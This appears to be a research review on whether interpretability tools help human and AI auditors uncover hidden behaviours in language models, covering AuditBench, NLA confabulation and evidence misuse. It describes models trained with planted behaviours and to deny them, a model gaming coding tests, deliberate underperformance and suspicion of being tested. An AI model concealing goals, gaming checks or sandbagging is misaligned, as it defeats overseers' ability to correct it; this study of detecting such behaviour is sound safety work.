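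Denamganaï's experiment on one publicly released NLA helps explain why a tool might be better at suggesting themes than at checking claims. The experiment used the part of the NLA that rebuilds activations as a stand-in for a human overseer, and scored each description by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the real one. The NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which, with 35 cases, is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The false claims were all about the conversation, so an overseer could check them by reading it. The experiment did not test how well NLAs distinguish true from false claims about a model's plans or motives.

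No experiment has yet tested these differences separately. Agents in the games had to find something that was not in the transcript, while predictors in CHIVE had to check something already in it. To separate the two differences, an agent could judge claims about prompt edits for the model with the hidden reward-model objective. If the NLA helped, the content of the activations would matter more than whether the agent had to find an explanation or check one.

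### What the tools were compared with

Some interpretability tools look less useful when an experiment compares them with a simpler method. In the human game, semantic search was as good as the SAE at finding documents from a general prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined tools that use a model to describe activations in words. On some of the tasks researchers had used to evaluate these tools, the describing model did just as well when it received the original text instead of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five tests they used to track their NLA's progress. They used those tests to compare versions of the NLA, not to show that it was better than reading the text.

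Companies often omit this comparison when they use interpretability on real models. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. Someone reading only the transcripts might also notice which ones looked like tests. Most published case studies don't include such a reader, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added.

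In the 2026 audit, agents without the NLA could still question the model but almost never won, so a missing baseline can't explain the result. CHIVE is also a limited guide to real audits, because most of its behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or a strange choice in a story. More complex behaviour, such as deceiving a grader, might leave clearer traces in the activations.

### The overseer's own ability

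Whether internal evidence adds anything also depends on how much the overseer can learn from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text, and tried 32 wordings of the request. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so there was less for an NLA to add.

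CHIVE's predictors were all far more capable than their targets, so they may have already learned most of what they could from the transcripts. A weaker model judging a stronger one is in a position more like Qwen's. It might gain more from the same tools, but it might also be less able to notice when an NLA description is wrong.

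## Why can correct evidence fail to help an auditing agent?

When a tool's output contains something the transcript lacks, the overseer still has to find it and draw the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigator agents often fail to do this. They use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool surfaces correct evidence but the agent's verdict does not improve.

### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

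The models in *AuditBench* are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They planted it in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then taught the models not to confess. They trained some only on conversations that another AI had rewritten to remove confessions. They trained the rest the same way but also penalised the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of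 hiding them make 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and most configurations added one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 configurations, with 16 runs for each model.

The best-performing tools were black-box, meaning they use only the target model's inputs and outputs. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, it must begin its answer with words the agent chose. Each tool also came in a scaffolded version, in which an auxiliary model writes many varied inputs and a program runs them all.

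| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 58.0% figure depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. These models tend to reproduce such documents when they continue raw text. On models trained on demonstrations, the method had a modest advantage, which largely disappeared when training had also penalised confessions.

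Five tools read or altered activations: SAE features, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Their average effect, in percentage points compared with chat alone, also varied with the training:

| | Trained on documents | Trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions rewritten | +6.7 | about 0 |
| Confessions also penalised | −3.5 | −3.8 |

Honesty steering lowered these averages. In the top left cell, it did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points better. The activation oracle and the second kind of steering helped most. SAE features and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

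### Filtering the readings

The raw readings were too long and noisy for the agent to use, so the researchers filtered them. They put the SAE readings through the two filters described earlier, for formatting and for a common theme. They asked the activation oracle the same question five times at each token and filtered its answers for coherence, with a cut-off of 0.6 in their stand-alone tests. For the logit lens, they kept only tokens where the words at layer 50 differed sharply from the model's final prediction, which is sensible because the transcript already shows roughly what the model finally predicted.

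Sheshadri and colleagues chose the SAE cut-off of 0.4 by trying 11 values on 12 of the models. Lower values let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many useful tokens. The 12 models included the versions of PRISM-4 biased against AI regulation, so the SAE tool had an advantage on the running example. None of the 12 came from the group whose training penalised confessions, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on that group.

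### Testing a tool without an agent

Full audits are expensive, so the researchers used two stand-alone tests while developing the tools. In the first, Haiku received all of a tool's output in a single prompt and made ten guesses, which the researchers marked the same way as in a full audit. In the second, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the true behaviour and asked it to judge whether each item of output would help an auditor who didn't know that behaviour. A tool passed this test on a given model if Sonnet judged that at least 10% of its output would help.

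The second test is much easier than an audit because the judge knows what to look for. It also scores misleading and uninformative items the same, since neither would help, although a misleading item can waste many of an agent's turns. Both tests also used shorter packages. Their SAE readings came from one question, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received readings from 50 prompts. A tool could therefore do worse in a full audit partly because the agent had more to read.

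*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adapter, a small trained addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe behaviours it has learned. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models (89%) stated their planted behaviour correctly at least once, but an agent that could use the adapter succeeded in only 59% of audits. This was still better than the 53% it achieved with the next best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues later fixed faulty training data in *AuditBench* and repeated their experiments, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 58.0% above.

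Some of that 30-point gap comes from the evidence rather than the agent. "At least once" is a generous standard, because a model may meet it while also describing many behaviours it doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform. Something like underperformance was described in 33.0% of these models' answers, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models without that fault. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model deliberately underperforms.

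### Tools the agent barely used

In two thirds of their runs, agents with a plain text completion tool never called it. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version of the tool reliably revealed. Agents with prefilling often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway, and learned nothing new from them.

The rise from about 35% to 58% came from a fixed routine that tried 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, where the agent would have tried a few or none. It didn't require a more capable AI, because the auxiliary model in the scaffolded tools was also Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent was instructed not to spend turns on a tool "just because it exists", which may have contributed to the problem.

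Underuse of this kind doesn't explain the weak results of the SAE, the oracle and the logit lens, because these tools had no settings and each returned its whole package in a single call.

### Noise that displaces exploration

Some tools led agents away from methods that would have worked. One configuration gave the agent 50 summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic. Most of Petri's standard scenarios give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

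The summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents that read them identified the models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, successful runs fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never considered. This resembles anchoring in human judges.

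The 25,000-token limit didn't include tool output, so reading the summaries didn't reduce the agent's budget for questions. By Good's theorem, an ideal auditor would not expect to do worse after reading evidence that uses none of its budget. Haiku did worse because of how it divided its effort after reading the summaries.

Honesty steering was more harmful. For every question, the agent saw the target's normal answer and another from a version steered towards honesty. The steered answers often included confessions of faults the target didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating those faults. Unlike dilution, a false confession gives the agent a specific wrong answer to pursue.

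The way the researchers built the steering vector probably encouraged false confessions. They ran each target on two versions of a conversation with an imaginary parenting adviser instructed to play down parents' worries. The adviser admits to being designed that way in one version and denies having any such goal in the other. The vector is the difference between the target's activations on the two versions. Adding it while the target answers other questions could make the target more likely to confess, whether or not it has anything to confess.

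*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved honesty steering by using new pairs of examples and applying the vector differently. On the document-trained models, the investigator's success rate was 83–91%, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the original tool. Honesty steering had therefore failed mostly because of a fault in the original tool. A packager could also check for false confessions by steering the original Llama in the same way and discarding any admission that both models make.

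### Evidence that never becomes the right hypothesis

SAE features helped most clearly with the bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, when tested on the version of PRISM-4 that was trained on documents and had its confessions rewritten but not penalised. The regulation features led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until the model showed a bias specific to AI.

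If the features made no difference, a rise from 1 to 8 would happen by chance in roughly one comparison in 130. The researchers could choose their example from 56 models, so the figures alone are not very strong evidence. Chance is a less likely explanation because the agent changed direction after reading the features, and because agents with the activation oracle succeeded 14 times out of 16 on the same model. Even if the whole improvement is real, seven extra successes on one model add less than one percentage point to the average over all 56.

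Equally relevant features did not help agents audit another model, which cheats on programming problems that have no solution. It writes code that returns the expected answers to the test cases and presents that code as a complete solution. The SAE showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. Agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and did not find the cheating.

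Once the agent knows the topic, the two faults differ in how much more work they take to find. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all questions about AI bills would reveal PRISM-4's bias against regulation, but only one programming question in 50 is impossible to solve. After ten questions on the right topic, the agent would have a 99.9% chance of seeing the bias and an 18% chance of seeing the cheating. To improve its chance of seeing the cheating, it has to think of impossible problems by itself.

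An agent can also see the behaviour and misidentify it. One model was planted with a tendency to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a familiar fault in chat models. Bayes' rule has the same limitation, because evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that nobody has considered.

User sampling avoided much of this difficulty with the model that favours Anthropic researchers, because the tool's output was the trigger and the agent didn't need to work one out from a topic. When the target had to write the user's message, it produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic". The agent could send such a message back, see the excessive praise, and compare it with the response to someone from another company. With the scaffolded version of this tool, the agent succeeded in 15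 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations. None of the tools that use activations helped.

A packager could try to give SAE labels the same advantage by attaching suggested tests. For the programming feature, the tests might be one solvable problem, one impossible problem and one with misleading test cases. Nobody has tested whether this would help.

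### Clues in the model's own reasoning

Wang and colleagues (October 2026) compared the relevant information available to an auditor with the auditor's success. They trained 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

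The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, first saw ten of a model's answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. Another AI scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5. With chat alone, the auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. This matched how often the models revealed each bias in their written reasoning. Of the biased answers, 79% openly relied on the patient's race, 44% on gender and only 9% on age. Across the models, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the auditor's score, although differences between the three biases may account for much of the correlation.

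This correlation concerns visible text. For internal evidence, Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it translates a model's activations into words, but it first accounts for how later layers usually transform them. Among models with the race bias, the lens produced more bias-related words for those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Medical knowledge was more weakly correlated with the score of an auditor that used the lens (0.29). Some information may have been lost between the lens's output and the auditor's verdict, but random variation in the scores could also weaken the correlation. The researchers didn't directly test whether more bias-related words led to better verdicts.

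In one case, the lens raised the average score from 3.44 to 4.44. The model had chosen the lowest dose for an Asian man, and the lens showed "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor cited these words and identified underdosing. The model's written reasoning already included the claim that the patient's Asian origin might affect his metabolism, so the words helped mainly by drawing attention to something in the transcript.

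Steering had the opposite effect on a model with the age bias. The steered reply to one question invented a prescription for lithium, which the normal reply had not mentioned. The auditor then suspected that the model linked bipolar disorder with lithium, and in one run it spent all its remaining effort on this idea. It never tested the patient's age, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. Across all models with the age bias, steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points. On the race bias, all three tools helped on average. The tools were least helpful on the age bias, where auditors most needed information from inside the model because its reasoning rarely mentioned age.

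The auditor also stopped early. With chat alone, it used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, although its instructions encouraged it to use most of them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside interpretability. Ten configurations of AI agents were good at judging whether a described action was justified, but they did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves, often because they stopped investigating or acted too soon.

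### Would a stronger investigator close the gap?

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 in every run, so *AuditBench* doesn't test this directly. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a related result, that more capable models were generally better at detecting sabotage (a correlation of 0.59 across nine models). The models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that replacing an auditor with a more capable one would improve the verdicts.

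A stronger agent would probably think of better hypotheses. It might realise that a feature about programming contests is a reason to test with an impossible problem, and it might keep asking questions after the third or fourth. It would also succeed more often with chat alone, so its verdicts could improve while the benefit of the tool stayed the same or shrank. To measure how that benefit changes, an experimenter would have to run both the weak and the strong agent with and without each tool.

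Greater ability helps less when the output lacks the necessary information. The predictors in CHIVE were far more capable than Haiku, but Karvonen and colleagues still found no benefit from the tools. False confessions are difficult to recognise from the text alone, and even a strong agent might need a sound model for comparison. Some planted faults may hardly appear at all. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of the 13 smaller *AuditBench* models tested, which were based on Qwen3-14B, showed their planted behaviour both more than half the time when triggered and clearly more often than the original Qwen.

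A stronger investigator may also be unavailable when the target is among the most capable models. The developer would then have to rely on improvements that work with a weak investigator. Scaffolding and the better steering vector both raised a weak investigator's success rates considerably, although the largest gains came on models trained on documents about their own faults.

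## Which forms of internal evidence are used well, and which are misread?

The agents in *AuditBench* often left a tool unused or drew the wrong conclusion from its output. An overseer can also cite internal evidence readily but read too much into it. Yoo's experiment tests this most directly because it changed only the evidence package.

### One task, ten evidence packages

The task used 60 passages from AGORA, a collection of laws and other documents about AI governance. A small AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote ten reports on each passage, one for each evidence package, for a total of 600. Each report covered the policy issues the passage raised, such as who had to do what. Qwen had to quote the words that supported each finding, and cite an entry from the evidence package only if it directly supported a finding. The internal evidence came from an even smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the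 same passage.

The ten packages were:

- The passage alone.
- A surface package, with up to five sentences that a program picked from the passage because they contained words such as "risk" or "compliance".
- Five packages with evidence from one tool each: SAE features with labels that people had reviewed, SAE features with raw automatic labels, logit lens words, steering results, or short prose hypotheses about the activations.
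- A combined package, with everything from the single-tool packages except the raw labels.
- A hybrid package, with both the surface and the combined evidence.
- A shuffled control, with the combined evidence from a different passage. Qwen didn't know about the swap.

Yoo's five human reviewers wrote a brief on what a good report about each passage should contain before they saw any reports. They then scored the 240 reports from four of the packages on scales of 1 to 5. Grounding is how well a report ties its main claims to the passage. Misuse is how far it overreads internal evidence, cites too much of it or relies on irrelevant items, so a high score is bad.

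| Package | Average number of items | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 19.7 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 23.0 | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled | 19.7 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Qwen averaged 10.13 citations per report with the combined package and 3.87 with the surface package. Its reports were about equally correct with both, but those written with the combined package were less well grounded for 53 of the 60 passages and less useful for 41. One passage contained two articles from China's rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 29 requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential, and Article 30 lets people report violations. Qwen covered both articles with the surface package, but with the combined package it wrote about confidentiality and legal liability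 and left out the right to report violations.

With the hybrid package, Qwen covered both articles and got full marks for grounding. Across all 60 passages, the hybrid reports were as correct and well grounded as the surface reports, and slightly more useful. Usefulness rose for 17 passages, fell for 3 and stayed the same for 40, but misuse rose for all 60.

Yoo suggests that the surface sentences may have kept the reports tied to the passage, with the internal evidence mattering less. The experiment can't confirm this, because the hybrid package was also the largest and most varied. A hybrid package with only three or four items would separate the two explanations. Another useful test would be a hybrid package with internal evidence from the wrong passage. If the resulting reports were just as useful, the content of the internal evidence could not explain the improvement.

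### Readable labels attract citations

When given the combined package, Qwen cited 93.2% of the available SAE entries, 33.9% of the logit lens entries, 3.1% of the steering entries and 2.8% of the prose entries. It repeatedly used broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability". Yoo concludes that Qwen read the internal evidence shallowly rather than ignoring it.

The high citation rate for SAE labels may partly reflect how few there were. Qwen cited 68 SAE entries and 232 logit lens entries. These counts and the percentages imply that the 60 packages contained only about 73 SAE entries, little more than one each, but about 680 logit lens entries. An auditor that cited a few entries of each kind from each package would have cited most of the SAE entries.

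It was also reasonable for Qwen to skip the prose. A program had written it from the SAE labels, so it mostly repeated them, and each entry came with a warning that it was only a substitute for a real activation oracle's output. The 2.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an overseer would treat an NLA description.

The reports from single-tool packages, which reviewers scored for 20 of the passages, are better evidence about labels. Reports with reviewed SAE labels averaged 3.15 for grounding and 3.25 for misuse. Reports with raw automatic labels averaged 1.25 and 4.00, the same as reports with logit lens words. Checking the labels may therefore have helped a great deal, although the package with raw labels also left out context and caveats.

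### The shuffled control

A shuffled control keeps the form of the evidence but takes its content from another case. If an overseer treats the shuffled evidence like the real evidence, the overseer is responding to the form.

Qwen cited the shuffled evidence 9.65 times per report, almost as often as the real evidence. It cited 95.9% of the shuffled SAE entries and 93.2% of those from the right passage. A citation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97 (93.2 divided by 95.9) as evidence that the label is relevant. It shows that Qwen used the entry but gives a reader almost no reason to think that the entry supports the claim.

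In 39 of the 60 shuffled reports, Qwen was largely right about the passage but cited evidence from a different one. Only 3 of these 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. One report correctly identified the main obligation in a passage on the right to an explanation under the EU AI Act, but supported it with SAE labels and logit lens words from another passage. A regulator who checked only whether the conclusion was right would miss the mismatch. An automatic check that every cited entry exists in the package would also miss it, because the shuffled entries are in the package.

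Qwen's instructions described the passage as the main source of truth and the evidence entries as only hypotheses or pointers. The entries also carried caveats. Each SAE entry included the text where the feature was active, so a careful auditor could have noticed that this text was not in the passage. These caveats and source details were not enough to make Qwen check the entries against the passage.

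The shuffled evidence also lowered the reports' average correctness score to 3.63, compared with 4.60 when the internal evidence came from the right passage. For example, one passage listed exceptions to the EU's category of high-risk AI, but stated that systems that profile people always count as high-risk. With shuffled evidence, Qwen reported a gap in risk assessment and missed part of the rule on profiling. This looks like over-reliance, but it can't be confirmed because the reviewers did not score the reports written from the passage alone.

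### How far to trust the scores

The misuse scores partly follow from the design. The surface package contains no internal evidence to misuse, so all 60 of its reports scored 1. All 60 shuffled reports scored 5, although some relied on the wrong evidence more than others. The reviewers also gave every combined report a 4 for usefulness. Scores this uniform suggest that the reviewers were partly rating the type of package, which they could often recognise from the citations.

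Yoo compared two reviewers' scores for 20 passages. They gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25 for correctness, 0.46 for usefulness and 0.50 for grounding. The hybrid package's gain of about a quarter of a point in usefulness is small compared with this disagreement, but the combined package's loss of 1.27 points in grounding is much harder to dismiss.

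Overseers misused larger evidence packages more (a correlation of 0.46), but these packages were no more or less useful. Since the packages differed in both size and form, this doesn't show that size caused the misuse. Comparing packages of equal size would help separate the effects of size and form. Hiding the labels and showing only the numbers would test whether readable words cause the overreading.

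Qwen2.5-7B is also a weak auditor by current standards, and a stronger one might notice that evidence comes from the wrong passage. More importantly, the text already contains everything needed to answer the question, so internal evidence was more likely to distract the auditor than to help it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an overseer can misuse internal evidence, but it doesn't test whether the same package would help with a question that the text leaves open, such as whether PRISM-4 has a hidden bias.

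### When the label itself is wrong

A label from the right case can also mislead an overseer. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 automatic labels for Gemma 2 2B features, taken from the same family of SAEs as those in the evidence packages. They judged that 19 labels (38%) failed. Seven didn't match the range of text that activates the feature. Seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

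Automatic scoring can favour feature labels that are too simple. In a common method, an AI model uses the label to predict which sentences will activate the feature. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human expert's label that also included "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Across 27 features, experts' labels averaged 58% and automatic ones 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for the scoring model to apply. If they are right, a high score doesn't show that a label covers everything the feature responds to. The strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, but the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier.

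A simple way to test a feature's label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" did not respond to such text and instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. For PRISM-4, a reviewer could write several criticisms of governments that have nothing to do with AI and check whether the "criticism of government" feature responds to them.

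Passing this test shows what activates a feature, but not what the feature does. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that a readable label doesn't establish that a feature plays the role of the concept it names in the model's computation.

Yoo used activation patching to look for activations that affect Gemma's answers. Gemma answered short two-choice questions about how binding a rule was or who had authority. Each question had an original version and an altered one that called for a different answer. The experiment copied one activation from the original run into the altered run and measured how far Gemma moved back towards the original answer:

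R = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term is Gemma's preference for the original answer over the other one. An R of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference. For questions about how binding a rule was, only two layers passed the test, both at the last token of the prompt, with R values of 0.20 and 0.14. No layer passed for questions about authority. When the instructions were worded differently, no layer passed for either kind of question.

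The patching found only a weak, narrow effect, while Qwen's reports freely cited broad policy labels. Because the patching used different questions from the audits, it doesn't show that any particular label was irrelevant.

### False details in fluent prose

Invented details, like the white jacket in the description of the carrot couplet, are common in NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations against the text Opus was reading. Claims about the theme of the text were true more often than claims about specific details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for names of people, places and the like, and 24% for other details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a false claim that the text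 mentioned a particular chronicle.

NLAs for smaller models make even more unsupported claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four publicly released NLAs and found that the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of their claims. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for a small Qwen model correctly described a sentence about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

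The descriptions were still informative enough that another AI model, using only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The count of unsupported claims also has a limitation for safety work. The main reason to use an NLA is to get accurate reports of thoughts that appear nowhere in the text, and this test would count those reports as unsupported.

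NLAs can keep producing false details because their training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be reconstructed accurately, even if some of the claims in them are false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation but still be wrong about what the activation does.

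Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the details matter by changing one claim at a time in a released NLA's descriptions. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims clearly affected the rebuilt activation when changed. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed content that the activation was known to contain. Rewording the descriptions also had little effect, but hiding their content words made the rebuilt activation much worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the descriptions' general meaning.

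Zhang and Turner started an NLA's training with deliberately false descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal NLA, accounting for 68% of their variance compared with 70%, but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. A high reconstruction score in an evidence package therefore gives an overseer little reason to trust individual sentences in an NLA's descriptions.

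### Why repeated themes are more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and checked which claims about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of earlier ones. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. This is probably because the theme of a passage remains in the activations from one token to the next, while the NLA writes each description separately and often invents different details, such as the singer's three false names.

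Suppose a true theme appears in 60% of the descriptions of neighbouring tokens and an invented one in 10%. Each repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the theme being true. But if the NLA tends to produce the same false theme for a certain kind of text, ten repetitions may be little stronger evidence than one. The same may be true of agreement between several tools applied to one activation.

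*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of repetition misleading an overseer. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe how further training had changed a model's activations. An AI judge treated stock material that recurred in the descriptions as the main finding, and its conclusions rarely mentioned the model's misaligned behaviour. Whoever prepares the evidence could also run the NLA on an aligned model and remove phrases that appear equally often in both sets of descriptions.

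Important content can also appear only once. When Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to models playing Taboo, the descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else, and averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens made the word harder to find. When a model invented a fact because a tool was broken, the signs of invention were spread across the invented text, so averaging over that text made them easier to find. An overseer who reads only for repeated themes would probably be better at catching the invented fact than the secret word.

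The research on repetition covers claims about the text, which a reader can check. It doesn't show that repetition also separates true from false claims about a model's plans or motives. Ten consecutive mentions of hostility to regulation could still come from the question PRISM-4 was given rather than from its motives.

The wording of such claims can make them seem more certain than they are. For example, the suspicion of a "constructed scenario" in the blackmail test reads like a statement by Opus 4.6, but the NLA generated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions became less common, or at least no more common, when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the activation represented only that the prompt looked artificial, and not a belief about being tested. They worry that a regulator will treat the descriptions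 as testimony, and treat the absence of incriminating ones as evidence that the model is innocent.

### Making the prose more accurate

Penalising false claims can make an NLA's descriptions vague. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the NLA's descriptions contained fewer false claims but also less detail. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the normal NLA invented the detail that it came from a student organisation at Berkeley. The penalised NLA described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, in a "likely university setting". Vague descriptions are more often true, but they fit more cases, so their likelihood ratios are closer to 1.

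Adding the penalty only briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims much more accurate, with only a small increase in vagueness. But the AI judge that set the rewards ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. The improved NLA may therefore seem more trustworthy to an overseer without being any more accurate about motives.

Lek and colleagues changed the training more fundamentally by teaching NLAs to capture the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. For Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, while the descriptions remained about as useful.

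Dingeto instead trained a small language model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Checking an NLA's claims against the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. This works only for facts chosen in advance, so it couldn't check an unexpected claim about a motive.

### How people respond to technical detail

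Most of the evidence on human readers comes from older research on other kinds of technical detail. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant information about the brain. People without training in neuroscience and students taking a course in it found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included this information, but experts did not.

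Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues repeated the result in 2015 and found that adding brain images made no further difference. An earlier claim that the images themselves are persuasive has weaker support. Robert Michael and colleagues tested it in 2013 in experiments with almost 2,000 people and found little or no effect. In 2024, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small overall effect of irrelevant neuroscience. The effect was larger for text than for images, and larger on people's ratings of their satisfaction or understanding than on their ratings of how convincing something was or their verdicts as mock jurors. Internal evidence might similarly make a safety board more satisfied with a report on PRISM-4 without changing its decision much.

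Specialists can also misread tools made for them. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about charts that show how each input affects a model's predictions. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model calculated house prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The two studies used different tasks, but both results suggest that access to a model's workings can make people less critical of it.

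Yoo did not test whether shuffled evidence would also fool human auditors. A company could find out by giving some reviewers of PRISM-4 readings from an unrelated model that is sound, in the same layout as the real ones. If these reviewers cited as many labels and became as suspicious as reviewers with the real readings, neither group's suspicion would be evidence about PRISM-4.

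## Should overseers see conclusions or only the evidence?

A package on PRISM-4 can end with a verdict, such as "this model is probably biased", or stop at the readings. A verdict saves the overseer work, and its writer may understand the tools better than the overseer. But an overseer who trusts a wrong verdict may make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Over-reliance means doing worse with help than without it in cases where the help is wrong. To measure it, an experimenter needs cases with known answers and has to score those where the help was wrong separately.

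### Ten groups of fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Specially trained raters had already established the right answer for each sentence.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check one sentence at a time. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, it might quote a US government table that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g, compare this with the 40 mg an adult needs each day, and conclude that the sentence is accurate. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and took the share of valid runs that agreed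 with it as the assistant's confidence.

The assistant was right about 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% for ordinary raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. A company would most want human judgment in these cases, so the researchers tested which parts of the assistant's output would help people judge these sentences.

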